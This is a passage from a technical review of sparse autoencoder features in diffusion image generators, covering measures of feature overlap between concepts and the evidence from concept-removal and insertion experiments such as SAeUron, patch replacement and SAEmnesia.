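A test with equal numbers of each object also makes a feature look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose a feature is active in 90% of the patches that show a dog and in 1% of all other patches. If dogs fill half of the patches in a test set, about 99% of the patches where the feature is active show a dog. But if dogs fill only 1% of the patches in the images people generate, then out of 10,000 patches, 100 show a dog, and the feature is active in 90 of them. It is also active in 99 of the other 9,900, so only 90 / 189 ≈ 48% of the patches where it is active show a dog.

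The feature is the same in both cases. When dogs are this rare, it would have to be active in only about 0.1% of the patches without dogs for 90% of the patches where it is active to contain one. Measuring such a low rate takes many thousands of patches without dogs.

The feature's precision is the share of its active patches that show a dog, here 48%, and its recall is the share of dog patches in which it is active, here 90%. Gurnee and colleagues use these two measures to diagnose what is wrong with a selected neuron. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron is polysemantic or represents something more general, such as animals, while high precision with low recall suggests that it represents something more specific, such as one breed. Researchers have to look at the false alarms to distinguish a general feature from a polysemantic one. If most of the 99 false alarms here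 show wolves and foxes, the feature probably represents dog-like animals. If they show sofas and bread, it probably doesn't represent a single concept.

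## Measuring overlap between the features of different concepts

A feature for dog-like animals helps to find dogs, but it is also active for wolves and foxes. The main claim for sparse autoencoders is that different concepts mostly use different features. "Different features" could mean that the feature sets of two concepts are distinct (not identical), disjoint (with no features in common) or independent (changing the features in one set doesn't affect the other concept).

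The sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} are distinct but not disjoint. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} are disjoint, but they may not be independent, because features 2 and 3 could have similar decoder directions or later layers could combine their effects. Removing one concept without affecting another requires independence, which researchers can test only by changing features and looking at the resulting images. When Cywiński and Deja removed the concept of fish, most rabbits in the generated images became unrecognisable too. Distinctness and disjointness are easier to measure because they require only the activations and the decoder directions.

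### Distinct sets are easy to obtain

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of examples and look for a group of features that are all active on exactly those examples. If "dog" and "cat" each have such a group, the two groups must differ, because one group can't pick out two different sets of examples. Showing that the groups differ therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that an autoencoder's features can be used to distinguish concepts.

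The researchers also calculate how many concepts can have distinct sets. If an autoencoder has d features and each concept uses at most k of them, the number of concepts is at most

C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) + … + C(d, k),

where C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of d. With 100 features and sets of one or two, this gives 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 concepts. The same 100 features form only 50 disjoint pairs.

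If all 5,050 sets are in use, each feature belongs to 100 of them, one by itself and 99 paired with another feature. Each concept then has its own set, but every feature is extremely polysemantic. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the number of possible sets doesn't guarantee that individual features are monosemantic. It doesn't even guarantee that different sets are active on different inputs.

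Sharing features between concepts saves more features as the number of concepts grows. A million concepts need at least a million features if their sets have to be disjoint, but at least 1,414 if the sets only have to be distinct and can have up to two members. UnlearnCanvas has only 20 objects, so an autoencoder with 20,480 features could give each object 1,024 features of its own. A general image generator has to represent far more than 20 concepts, so even if the sets for these objects were disjoint, that would not show that all of its concepts have disjoint sets.

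For some concepts, disjoint sets would be a bad sign. Every dog is an animal, so a feature active on all animals is also active on all dogs. If a concept's set contains every feature active on all of its examples, the set for "dog" must include the set for "animal". The two sets can then be disjoint only if no feature is active on all animals. Feature absorption can cause this by leaving the "animal" feature inactive on dogs.

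### Four measures of overlap

Suppose a selection method picks three features for dogs and three for cats. The table gives invented shares of the activation within each set.

| Feature | Share for dogs | Share for cats |
|---|---|---|
| animal's head | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| dog's muzzle | 0.30 | 0 |
| floppy ears | 0.20 | 0 |
| whiskers | 0 | 0.25 |
| pointed ears | 0 | 0.15 |

The simplest measure is the shared count, which is 1 here. The Jaccard index divides the shared count by the number of features that appear in either set:

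J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 1/5 = 0.2.

Both measures treat all features equally, although the shared feature is by far the most active one. An overlap weighted by activation takes this into account. If p_i and q_i are feature i's shares for the two concepts, one such measure is

W = Σ min(p_i, q_i),

which is 0.5 in this example. If the head feature had a share of only 0.02 for each animal, W would be 0.02, while the shared count and the Jaccard index would stay the same.

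The fourth measure is the highest cosine similarity between any decoder direction in one set and any in the other. It equals 1 whenever the sets share a feature, so it is informative mainly when they don't. Without the head feature, the two sets in the table share no features. But if the directions for floppy and pointed ears have a cosine similarity of 0.8, subtracting one unit of "floppy ears" from the model's activations also lowers them by 0.8 along the direction for "pointed ears".

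The same overlap can look small or large depending on the measure. In the first ten denoising steps, Cywiński and Deja's method selects only a head feature for cats, and selects that feature and one other for dogs. The two sets share only one feature, but their Jaccard index is 0.5, and the dog set contains the whole cat set.

The Jaccard index can also be too low when the sets differ in size. The method selects 30 features for trees and two for dogs. If both dog features were among the 30 tree features, the index would be 2/30, or about 0.07. Dividing the number of shared features by the size of the smaller set would instead give 1.

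Because the method selects features again at each step, researchers also have to decide which steps to compare. If cats and dogs share one feature during only the first ten of 100 steps, they share an average of 0.1 features per step. This makes the overlap look negligible, although the early steps largely determine the layout of the image. Comparing feature sets only within the same step could miss a feature that represents cats at one step and dogs at a later one.

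### Overlap by chance

Two random sets of a and b features, drawn from n features, share ab/n features on average. For two sets of 20 drawn from 20,000, this is 0.02. Twenty objects form 190 pairs, which together would share only about four features, so typically at least 186 pairs would share none, even if the features were unrelated to the objects. A low shared count is therefore very weak evidence that features are specific to concepts.

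Random feature sets of the same sizes as Cywiński and Deja's would share about two features in total across all 190 pairs at a given step, so a high count is much more informative than a low one. If the features were chosen at random, the one for cats would match one of the two for dogs only about once in 10,000 attempts, so the shared head feature is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

This baseline assumes that the method could select any feature. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 features are active often enough to be candidates, two random sets of 20 share 0.4 features on average, and the 190 pairs share 76 in total. A fair baseline therefore draws its random sets from features that are about as active as the selected ones. This choice matters most for autoencoders with many dead features, such as the first ones trained on FLUX.1.

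Cosine similarity needs a baseline too, because the highest similarity between two sets of features tends to increase with the size of the sets. In a space with 1,280 dimensions, as in Cywiński and Deja's autoencoders, the highest similarity between two sets of 20 random directions averages about 0.08, compared with about 0.03 for two sets of two. The directions in a trained autoencoder are not random, so it is again better to draw the comparison sets from the autoencoder itself.

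### How the selection method reduces overlap

Researchers usually measure overlap between features that a method has already selected for being specific. Cywiński and Deja's score, for example, penalises a feature for its activity on other concepts. Suppose a feature has the same share s of the activation on m of N concepts and is inactive on the others. For each of those m concepts, its score is

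s − s(m − 1)/(N − 1) = s(N − m)/(N − 1).

With 20 objects, the subtraction has the following effect:

| Objects that use the feature | Score, as a percentage of s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 0% |

The score drops only slightly when two objects share a feature, but sharply when many do. Ten of the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas are animals. Suppose a general "animal" feature accounts for 10% of the activation on each of them, and each animal has its own feature that accounts for 6%. The general feature scores 0.053 and the specific ones score 0.06. A method that keeps one feature per animal would select ten different features, and the measured overlap would be zero even though the animals' most active feature is the one they share.

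The same problem affects any method that uses this score. *SAUCE* (2025) applies it to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, and keeps the highest-scoring features for each concept. Low overlap between those sets would again result partly from how the features were selected.

Tian and colleagues' rule prevents a target concept from sharing features with the retained concepts, but it doesn't prevent two targets from sharing features with each other. When the method removes several celebrities, it pools their feature sets whether or not they overlap. The rule could still provide a useful measure of overlap, because it first selects each concept's most active features and only then deletes those shared with the retained concepts. The proportion deleted shows how much the target overlaps with the retained concepts.

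The selection effect also limits what readers can learn from Cywiński and Deja's histogram of scores, from which they conclude that the autoencoder learns only a few concept-specific features. They mark the 99.999th percentile, which only one score in 100,000 exceeds. Each concept has 20,480 scores at each step, so on average one score is this high for every five combinations of concept and step.

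High scores are rare, but this doesn't show that the feature sets are disjoint, because the histogram combines the scores of all concepts without identifying which feature each score belongs to. The head feature that cats and dogs share would appear as two high scores, just as two separate features would. A feature that all 20 objects use equally would have a score of zero, like a feature that none of them use.

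### Comparing all active features

Comparing all the features that are active on each concept's images, before selecting any, avoids this effect. The comparison has to take into account how active each feature is, because nearly all concepts could share most of their features if every feature that is ever active counted. With 80 images of an object, 256 positions per image and 32 active features per position, there are 655,360 activations at each step, an average of 32 for every feature in the autoencoder.

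Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, compare the features of different objects in UnlearnCanvas. They use an ordinary autoencoder of Cywiński and Deja's design and SAEParate, which they train with concept labels to keep concepts apart. For each object, they average the feature activations over its images to get a centroid. The cluster rate is the share of images assigned to the right object using these centroids. A second score measures how similar the centroids of different objects are.

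The table gives the results for autoencoders trained on part of the data. It includes Matryoshka training, which uses no concept labels.

| Autoencoder | Cluster rate | Similarity between centroids |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Matryoshka | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| SAEParate | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| SAEParate with Matryoshka training | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The ordinary autoencoder's features identify the object in 93% of cases, so the objects have distinct patterns of activation, but these patterns overlap considerably. The similarity between their centroids is 0.73. If this is a cosine and each centroid consists of a part common to all objects and a part unique to one, the common part makes up 73% of the centroid's squared length. The Matryoshka autoencoder has less than half the similarity but almost the same cluster rate, which confirms that identification accuracy is a poor measure of how much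 the concepts share.

Centroids can be very similar even if the objects share few features that matter to them, because some features represent an image's position, lighting or background and are active whether the image shows a dog or a tower. Measuring overlap before selection therefore tends to overstate it, while measuring it afterwards tends to understate it. It would help to compare dogs with both cats and towers, and to compare two separate groups of dog images. If dogs resemble cats much more than towers, what all images have in common can't explain the difference. If the two groups of dog images have a similarity of only 0.8, then 0.73 between different objects is very high.

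The features of different concepts are less clearly distinct in a model that has not been fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. In a preliminary test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, a diffusion transformer, Kim and colleagues measured a cluster rate of 0.435 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.498 for SAEParate. Random assignment among the 20 objects would give 0.05, so the features contain information about the object, but they match the wrong object at least half the time. The test used only one layer, and it can't show whether the lower rate comes from the lack of fine-tuning, the different type of model or a poor choice of layer.

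### Which objects share features

Kim and colleagues also compare the features selected for every pair of objects. They select the features with Cywiński and Deja's score, then count how many the two objects share and find the highest cosine similarity between the two sets. In the ordinary autoencoder, they find "substantial redundancy" between the sets of different objects. In SAEParate, the objects in their main comparison share no selected features, and overlap across all 20 objects is considerably lower than in the ordinary autoencoder. The highest cosine similarities are also lower.

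With the ordinary autoencoder, the features selected for different objects overlap substantially, even though the score discards features that many objects use. Random sets would share almost nothing, so this overlap is hard to dismiss as an artefact. On this evidence, an ordinary autoencoder does not give objects disjoint feature sets, even in a model fine-tuned on only 20 objects.

The comparison with SAEParate is harder to interpret because the sets that work best for removal have about 15 features per object in Cywiński and Deja's autoencoder but 2.4 in SAEParate. Across the 190 pairs of objects, Cywiński and Deja's sets contain 43,166 pairs of features that could match, and SAEParate's contain 1,088. If Kim and colleagues used sets of these sizes, the shared count would be about 40 times lower for SAEParate even if every pair of features were equally likely to match. The highest cosine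 similarity would tend to be lower too. The similarity between centroids doesn't depend on the size of the selected sets, so it is better evidence that SAEParate separates the objects.

Kim and colleagues also trained probes to identify the object from the highest-scoring features for each concept, pooled across concepts. With SAEParate, the probes did well using one or two features per object. With the ordinary autoencoder, they needed more and still did worse. Shared features could explain this, because two objects with the same top feature contribute only one feature to the pool. But the result would be similar if each object had its own features and needed several of them, so the test doesn't distinguish overlap from feature splitting.

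The clearest known case of sharing is the head feature for cats and dogs, which is limited to the early steps. This is plausibly because the model has to place a head before it determines which animal the head belongs to. If so, cats and dogs have something in common at that stage, and an autoencoder with separate features for their heads would describe the model less accurately.

Features for ears and paws are another likely source of overlap, because many animals have these parts. Whether a "paw" feature is specific to dogs depends on how finely the autoencoder splits the concept of a paw. A wide autoencoder might have one feature for dogs' paws and another for cats' paws. These would not add to the count of shared features, but their decoder directions could still be very similar.

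Similar concepts can remain closer together than dissimilar ones even after training to separate them. When Kim and colleagues trained SAEParate to separate "naked woman", "naked man" and ordinary captions, the cluster rate was 1.00, but the similarity between centroids was 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the objects. The values are only roughly comparable because the two experiments used different models and numbers of concepts, but they fit the expectation that two concepts involving the human body have more in common than most pairs of objects.

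Artistic styles seem to share the fewest features. In each of three trials, Cywiński and Deja removed 49 styles, and the model could still generate the one that was left. If that style had relied mainly on a feature selected for one of the others, it should have disappeared too. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from a model that learned these styles from a perfectly balanced set of images. Styles that are more alike, such as those of two Impressionist painters, could share more features.

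### Combinations of style and object

Comparing a style with an object requires a single autoencoder for both. Kim and colleagues train one, but they treat each combination of object and style, such as "dogs in Cartoon style", as a single concept. They find that different combinations share substantially more selected features in the ordinary autoencoder than in SAEParate.

Some sharing of features is desirable here. An autoencoder with one feature for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles could describe all 1,000 combinations with 70 features. "Dogs in Cartoon style" and "Dogs in Ink Art style" would share the dog feature. If no two combinations shared features, the autoencoder would need at least 1,000 features, and it would have none for a combination absent from its training data.

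The selection method is likely to include such general features in the sets. UnlearnCanvas specifies 50 combinations to remove. When the target is "dogs in Cartoon style", two of the other 49 combinations also show dogs, and none is in Cartoon style. If these 49 are the comparison images, a general "dog" feature keeps 96% of its share in the score and a general "Cartoon" feature keeps all of it, so a feature for the combination itself has hardly any advantage over either. Switching off the two general features would remove the target, but it would also affect other dogs and cartoons.

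The 50 targets are also a poor sample for measuring this kind of overlap. They use each style exactly once, so no two targets share a style, and only 41 of their 1,225 pairs share an object. If the ordinary autoencoder had one feature for each object and style, active only for that object or style, only those 41 pairs would overlap. Any overlap between other pairs would have to come from less specific features, such as one for sketchy lines or one for four-legged animals. A better test would include every combination of a few styles and objects. It could show whether "dogs in Cartoon style" shares one feature with other dogs and another with other cartoons, or whether its features also appear in unrelated combinations.

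SAEParate's low overlap means something different in this experiment because its training pushes "dogs in Cartoon style" away from both other dogs and other cartoons, which encourages merged features for the combination. The generator may still represent "dog" and "Cartoon" separately and combine them when it produces the image.

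## Removing or inserting a concept through its features

A feature can reliably indicate a concept without helping the model draw it. For example, if most dogs in the images are on leads, a feature that is active on dog leads predicts dogs well, but switching it off would at best remove the lead. Even a feature that is active on the dog itself may have little effect if later layers use other information to draw the dog. Training makes a feature's decoder direction useful for reconstructing the activations, but the loss doesn't measure how later layers use that direction. Language models have the same problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that capture patterns in the input from features that influence the output, and *From Input to Output* (2026) describes features that respond to one concept but promote a related one.

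Researchers can find out what a feature does by changing it while the model generates an image. In a removal test, they suppress the features of a concept named in the prompt and check whether the concept disappears. In an insertion test, they add the features to an image that would otherwise lack the concept and check whether it appears.

### The SAeUron edit

Cywiński and Deja place the trained autoencoder between a cross-attention block and the next part of the U-Net. At every denoising step, they encode each patch's activation vector x into feature activations z. They then change only the features selected for the concept, and only in patches where such a feature is more active than its average over all the validation images:

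z′_i = γ · m_i · z_i

Here m_i is the feature's average activation on images with the concept, and γ is a negative number that sets the strength of the edit. All other activations stay the same. The decoder turns the edited activations back into a vector, and the method adds the original reconstruction error x − x̂. Most of the terms cancel, and the result is

x′ = x + Σ (z′_i − z_i) d_i,

where the sum runs over the edited features. The edit therefore moves the activation vector along a few decoder directions and does nothing else.

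For example, suppose a dog feature has an activation of 2 in some patch and an average of 0.5 on images of dogs. With γ = −15, its new activation is −15 × 0.5 × 2 = −15, so the vector moves 17 units against the feature's direction. Moving it 2 units would be enough to remove the feature's own contribution. Active features also had positive values in training, so the decoder was never trained on a value like −15.

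The edit makes image generation about 2% slower and doesn't change the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the edit, so the edit only protects models that users access through a service.

### Switching features off is not enough

Setting γ to zero switches the selected features off without pushing the activations any further. Cywiński and Deja included this setting when they tested different strengths on cats, dogs and towers. The table gives the average unlearning accuracy, in percent, for some of the combinations they tried.

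| Features edited | γ = 0 | γ = −5 | γ = −10 | γ = −20 | γ = −30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 16.3 | 61.3 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 15 | 6.0 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 95.3 | 78.3 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 78.7 |

With 30 features switched off, the classifier still recognised the object in more than nine out of ten images. The model can evidently draw the object without these features, perhaps because the remaining features, the reconstruction error or other blocks carry enough information. The object disappears only when the edit pushes the activations away from it. Successful removal therefore shows that the selected directions can influence the concept, but it is weak evidence that the model stores the concept in those features alone.

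A stronger edit doesn't always remove more. With 30 features, unlearning accuracy falls from 97.0% at γ = −20 to 78.7% at γ = −30, perhaps because the classifier labels some badly distorted images as the object being removed. The numbers also depend on the images. In the final test, one feature at γ = −15 removed 99.4% of cats, while the average for the three objects at that setting was 22.0% in this test.

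### Removing styles

Styles need a much weaker edit. Cywiński and Deja used one feature and γ = −1 for all 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas. Unlearning accuracy was 95.80%, and the classifiers still recognised 99.10% of the other styles and 99.40% of the objects. ESD had slightly higher unlearning accuracy but retained far fewer of the other styles.

Removing one style at a time is a fairly easy test, because a feature shared by two styles could go unnoticed among the 49 that remain. Removing 49 styles at once is harder. In Cywiński and Deja's three trials with randomly chosen styles, average unlearning accuracy was 99.29%, retention of the remaining style was 96.67%, and retention of objects was 95.00%. This is the best evidence so far that an autoencoder can give concepts separate features that also act independently.

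It is unclear how far this result extends beyond UnlearnCanvas. Each of these styles is a uniform effect that a commercial service applied to the same photographs, whereas a painter's style varies between pictures. The prompts used to train the autoencoder named all 50 styles. The classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it may label a remaining style correctly even if the edit has altered that style. Only three of the 50 styles were tested to see whether they survived the removal of all the others.

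The autoencoder that Cywiński and Deja trained on half of the styles gives some idea of what happens outside the closed set. Editing the features that best matched an unfamiliar style removed that style only about half the time. It also damaged other styles more, with retention of 67.38%, compared with 99.23% when the target was a familiar style.

Cywiński and Deja also inserted styles by giving the model an empty prompt and, at each step, adding the decoder direction of a style's highest-scoring feature to the activations. The resulting images resembled styles such as Picasso and Pastel. The features can thus produce these styles as well as suppress them, but the evidence is example images for five styles, with no count of how often insertion worked.

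### Removing objects

For objects, Cywiński and Deja's tuned values of γ range from −5 to −30. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which uses labels to tie each object to one feature, needed an average of only about −6. Even with tuning, Cywiński and Deja's method had an unlearning accuracy of 78.82%, with retention of 95.47% for other objects and 95.58% for styles. SalUn, which fine-tunes part of the model, scored higher on all three.

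Most of the failures come from five objects. After removal, the classifier still recognised 91.4% of humans, 73.0% of statues, 67.2% of trees, 53.4% of butterflies and 50.0% of towers. For the other 15 objects, the average was about 6%.

Average retention is high, but some objects suffer severe damage. Each row of the table shows the percentage of images of each of five animals that the classifier still recognised after Cywiński and Deja removed one of the animals.

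| Removed | Cats | Dogs | Rabbits | Fish | Frogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 99.6 | 97.8 |
| dogs | 4.2 | 0.0 | 92.8 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| rabbits | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.2 | 12.6 | 51.0 |
| fish | 99.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| frogs | 99.0 | 100.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 |

Removing cats also removes every dog and nearly every rabbit. Average retention for the other 19 objects is still 87.5%, because the classifier recognises most of them almost perfectly.

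Kim and colleagues attribute this kind of damage to shared features and report similar damage to other cartoons when the target is "dogs in Cartoon style". The head feature that cats and dogs share in the early steps fits this explanation. What rabbits and fish have in common is less clear. Both needed γ = −30, the strongest setting, so some of the damage may come from the size of the edit.

With an autoencoder trained for the purpose, the method also removes most nudity from images whose prompts tend to produce it. It hardly reduces abstract categories such as hate or harassment, which have no consistent visual form. Adversarial prompts optimised to bring back a removed concept rarely succeed for styles and nudity, though the results for objects are less clear.

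### Activations outside the normal range

The UnlearnCanvas scores don't measure whether an image is still good once the object is gone. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examined this for four autoencoders: SAeUron's, the one Surkov and colleagues trained on block up.0.1 of SDXL Turbo, and two that learned from labelled concepts, SAEmnesia and G-SAE.

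The researchers generated one image per object with and without the edit and recorded the activations of every patch. They repeated this with the weakest, median and strongest values of γ that each method uses. Most activation vectors had a length of around 100 without the edit, but some had a length of 1,000 with it. The first two columns of figures below show how many individual values and vector lengths fell outside the original distribution at the median strength.

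Cassano and colleagues then asked Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to look for artefacts such as grey blobs, ghostly outlines or nearly blank pictures. It found them in only 1–2% of unedited images. The last column gives the rate for patch replacement, an alternative described below.

| Autoencoder | Values outside | Lengths outside | Artefacts after edit | Artefacts after replacement |
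|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

More than half of the images that SAeUron edited had visible artefacts, and for birds the rate was 98.0%. In many of its successful removals, therefore, the object must be gone because the edit damaged the picture.

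Cassano and colleagues conclude that unusual activations cause the artefacts. This is plausible, since the later layers never received such activations in training, but the comparison between autoencoders supports it only weakly. The SDXL Turbo autoencoder produces three times as many values outside the normal range as SAeUron but only slightly more artefacts. G-SAE gives nearly all the vectors unusual lengths, yet it has the lowest artefact rate of the four. Some directions probably do more harm than others at the same distance from normal activations.

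The automatic check with Qwen2-VL also seems to have been too lenient. It detected artefacts in 39.5% of SAEmnesia's edited images, but when 18 people judged the results for a subset of 150 images, the majority saw artefacts in 90.7%.

### Replacing patches instead

Cassano and colleagues propose using the features only to find the object. Their method, patch embedding replacement, marks every patch where at least one selected feature is more active than its average, along with the neighboring patches. It then replaces each marked patch's activation vector with that of a randomly chosen unmarked patch from the same image. If the features mark a dog on a lawn, the dog's patches then hold activations from the lawn or the sky.

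The model itself produced each replacement vector at that step, so the vector's values are within the normal range. The arrangement of the patches can still be unusual, since a piece of sky may end up in the middle of the lawn. The method also has no strength setting to tune. It reduced artefacts for all four autoencoders, though the amount varied greatly between objects. With SAeUron's autoencoder, the artefact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans.

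Twenty-six people compared images edited with SAEmnesia to images edited with patch replacement. They preferred patch replacement in 95.5% of the judgements that expressed a preference. A fifth of the judgements were ties, and in nine out of ten ties they rated both images as bad.

The effect on removal and retention depends on the autoencoder. The table shows the scores for objects, in percent.

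| Autoencoder | Method | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | edit | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron | replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 84.35 |
| G-SAE | edit | 78.14 | 96.14 | 95.56 | 89.94 |
| G-SAE | replacement | 94.02 | 96.11 | 95.87 | 95.33 |

The best average, 95.33%, is slightly above SalUn's 94.28%, but it requires an autoencoder trained with labels. With SAeUron's ordinary autoencoder, replacement averages 84.35%, below the average of about 90% that Cywiński and Deja reported for their own edit on the same test. Cassano and colleagues list much lower retention for that edit than Cywiński and Deja do, and give a formula for it that omits the step that adds back the reconstruction error. This could explain the difference if they also ran the edit without that step.

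Replacement doesn't solve the problem of shared features either. If a cat feature is also active on dogs, replacement overwrites the dogs too. With SAeUron's autoencoder, it retained other objects slightly less well than the edit did. It also discards everything else in a marked patch, such as the lap a cat is sitting on. This hardly lowers scores on UnlearnCanvas because the benchmark's prompts name only one object.

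Replacing the neighbouring patches was essential with the ordinary autoencoder. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches in which a selected feature was active, unlearning accuracy fell from 85.37% to 49.12%. The activations around the object evidently contain enough information for the model to redraw it, even though the object's features are not active there. With G-SAE, leaving out the neighbours made almost no difference.

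Cassano and colleagues conclude that, in general, features suited to detecting a concept are not necessarily suited to controlling it. They have evidence for this from strong edits that remove objects, but they didn't test the much weaker edits that remove styles. Their experiment on SDXL Turbo is also not a fair test of object removal, because it used up.0.1, the block that mainly affects colour and texture, and both the edit and patch replacement removed only about 14% of the objects.

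### Whether the same features remove and insert

Baker also edited SDXL Turbo with the autoencoders of Surkov and colleagues, but he worked in down.2.1, the composition block. He tested whether the features each selection method picks for an object can both remove and insert it.

To test removal, Baker generated images of all 1,000 combinations of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas while applying an edit similar to SAeUron's. To insert a sandwich, for example, he started from a picture of another object, such as a bear, and added the decoder directions of the sandwich features in the area the bear occupied. The insertion ratio is the average change in the classifier's score for sandwiches divided by the average change in its scores for the other 19 objects. A ratio of 1 means the edit changed the sandwich score no more than it changed the other scores on average.

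The table shows the results with the strengths that worked best for removal in a search over generated images.

| Selection method | Unlearning | Other objects retained | Styles retained | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 93.7% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 2.48 |
| ESSI | 82.7% | 99.5% | 98.5% | 2.64 |
| Adaptive thresholding | 69.4% | 99.6% | 98.5% | 2.52 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 61.5% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.88 |

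SAeUron's feature selection is clearly the best for removal, and ESSI's is slightly ahead for insertion. However, the insertion ranking depends on the edit strength, and when Baker set this automatically with a probe, SAeUron scored 2.59 and ESSI 1.99. CASL, which also learns its own edit, did poorly on both tasks, though Baker notes that it was designed for a different model and tested on facial features. All the results come from a single random seed.

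With SAeUron's selection, all three removal scores are higher than those Cywiński and Deja obtained for objects, even though neither the model nor the autoencoder was trained on UnlearnCanvas. For cats, the average of unlearning accuracy and retention of other objects was 1.000. With 50 images of cats and 950 of other objects, this score is possible only if the classifier recognised no cats and labelled every other object correctly, including all 50 dogs. Removing cats therefore does not have to remove dogs too, as happened in Stable Diffusion 1.5. One possible reason is that SDXL Turbo generated these images in a single step, so there were no early steps in which cats and dogs could share a head feature. However, the score would also be 1.000 if the edit had turned every cat into a dog.

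Judging by the averages, the same features usually work for both removal and insertion, but the results for individual objects are much less consistent. The next table uses ESSI's features. The removal score is the average of unlearning accuracy and retention of other objects, so it is about 0.5 if the edit changes nothing.

| Object | Removal score | Insertion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.990 | 5.35 |
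| statues | 1.000 | 4.57 |
| frogs | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| rabbits | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| humans | 0.510 | 2.60 |

The features for dogs and statues work for both removal and insertion. Those for frogs and rabbits remove the animal almost perfectly, but adding them affects other objects at least as much as the intended animal. A poor choice of strength probably isn't the only reason, because the ratio of the effect on the animal to the effect on other objects was no higher at the two other strengths Baker tried. Removal may be easier because it only has to disrupt the drawing of a frog, while insertion has to supply everything that makes something look like one.

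The human concept shows the opposite pattern, with almost no removal and a fairly high insertion ratio. That ratio can be high even if the changes are too small to see, so it is less informative than it looks. It also uses absolute changes, so an edit that made the classifier less likely to detect a human would count too.

The choice of block matters more for insertion than for removal. With SAeUron's selection, the average removal score was similar in up.0.0 (0.942) and down.2.1 (0.960), but the insertion ratio was only 1.12 in up.0.0, compared with 2.48 in down.2.1. A block that adds local details may be able to spoil an object but not create one.

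Baker's automatic removal strengths let us compare detecting a concept with producing it directly. He trained a probe to recognise the object from the block's activations, then looked for the weakest edit after which the probe found the object in at most 5% of the patches where it had found it before. With ESSI's features and these strengths, the classifier still recognised the object in 32% of the finished images.

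For birds and the sea, the insertion ratio at the matching strength is zero, which implies the automatic method chose γ = 0. Switching the features off was enough to hide both objects from the probe, but the classifier still recognised them in nearly all the images. The stronger edit from the search raised the removal score from 0.510 to 0.995 for birds and from 0.500 to 0.880 for the sea. Later blocks can evidently restore an object that a probe no longer detects, perhaps because they also receive the prompt.

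### What a careful test needs

A large enough change in any direction can ruin an image, so a removal test should include random features as controls, matched to the selected features in how active they are and how far they move the activations. For insertion, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found that the selected features succeeded in 40% of cases, compared with 2% for matched random features and 4% for another concept's features. The other concept's features are the stricter control because they test whether any meaningful set of features would have the same effect.

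The test should cover several strengths, including γ = 0, because results from a single strength can be misleading. For example, the insertion ratio for fish was 0.81 at one of Baker's strengths and 2.24 at another. If researchers choose a strength based on its results, they need new images for the final test. Baker's search used different prompts from his evaluation, but the same objects and styles.

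Retention is most informative for concepts that resemble the target. If removing cats also removes dogs but leaves 18 other objects intact, average retention is still about 95%. Reporting the lowest score alongside the average would reveal this loss. Recording what replaces the target would also help, since a cat that becomes a dog and a cat that becomes a grey blob both count as successful removals.

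Image quality needs its own measure, especially for images from which the concept was removed. Retention scores leave these images out, and Cassano and colleagues found the artefacts in them. For insertion, the simplest measure is how often people or a classifier recognise the new object in the finished image.

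## Training the autoencoder to keep concepts apart

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can give cats and dogs a shared feature, or divide waterfalls among many features, because its loss depends only on how well it reconstructs the activations and how few features it uses. Several groups have therefore added concept labels to the training. For image generators, nobody has to label the images by hand, because a prompt such as "an image of dogs in Cartoon style" already names the object and the style.

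### Binding each concept to one feature

*SAEmnesia* starts from an ordinary autoencoder and finds the feature with the highest SAeUron score for each of the 20 objects and 50 styles in UnlearnCanvas. It then continues training with the loss

L = L_SAE + β(L_assign + η L_decor) + λ‖v‖₁.

L_SAE is the usual reconstruction loss, and v holds the activations before TopK. If T is the set of concepts named in the prompt and v_c is the activation of the feature assigned to concept c, the assignment loss is the average over all c in T of

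−log σ(v_c), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

For an image of a dog, this is 0.69 if the dog feature's activation is 0 and 0.05 if it is 3, so training pushes the activation up. The label applies to every patch of the image, so the dog feature should also become more active on the grass around the dog.

The assignment loss doesn't push the dog feature down on images of cats. TopK and the L1 penalty limit activity in general, but they don't depend on the labels. The last term, L_decor, is the average correlation between the features for objects and those for styles, so it separates "dog" from "Cartoon" but not from "cat".

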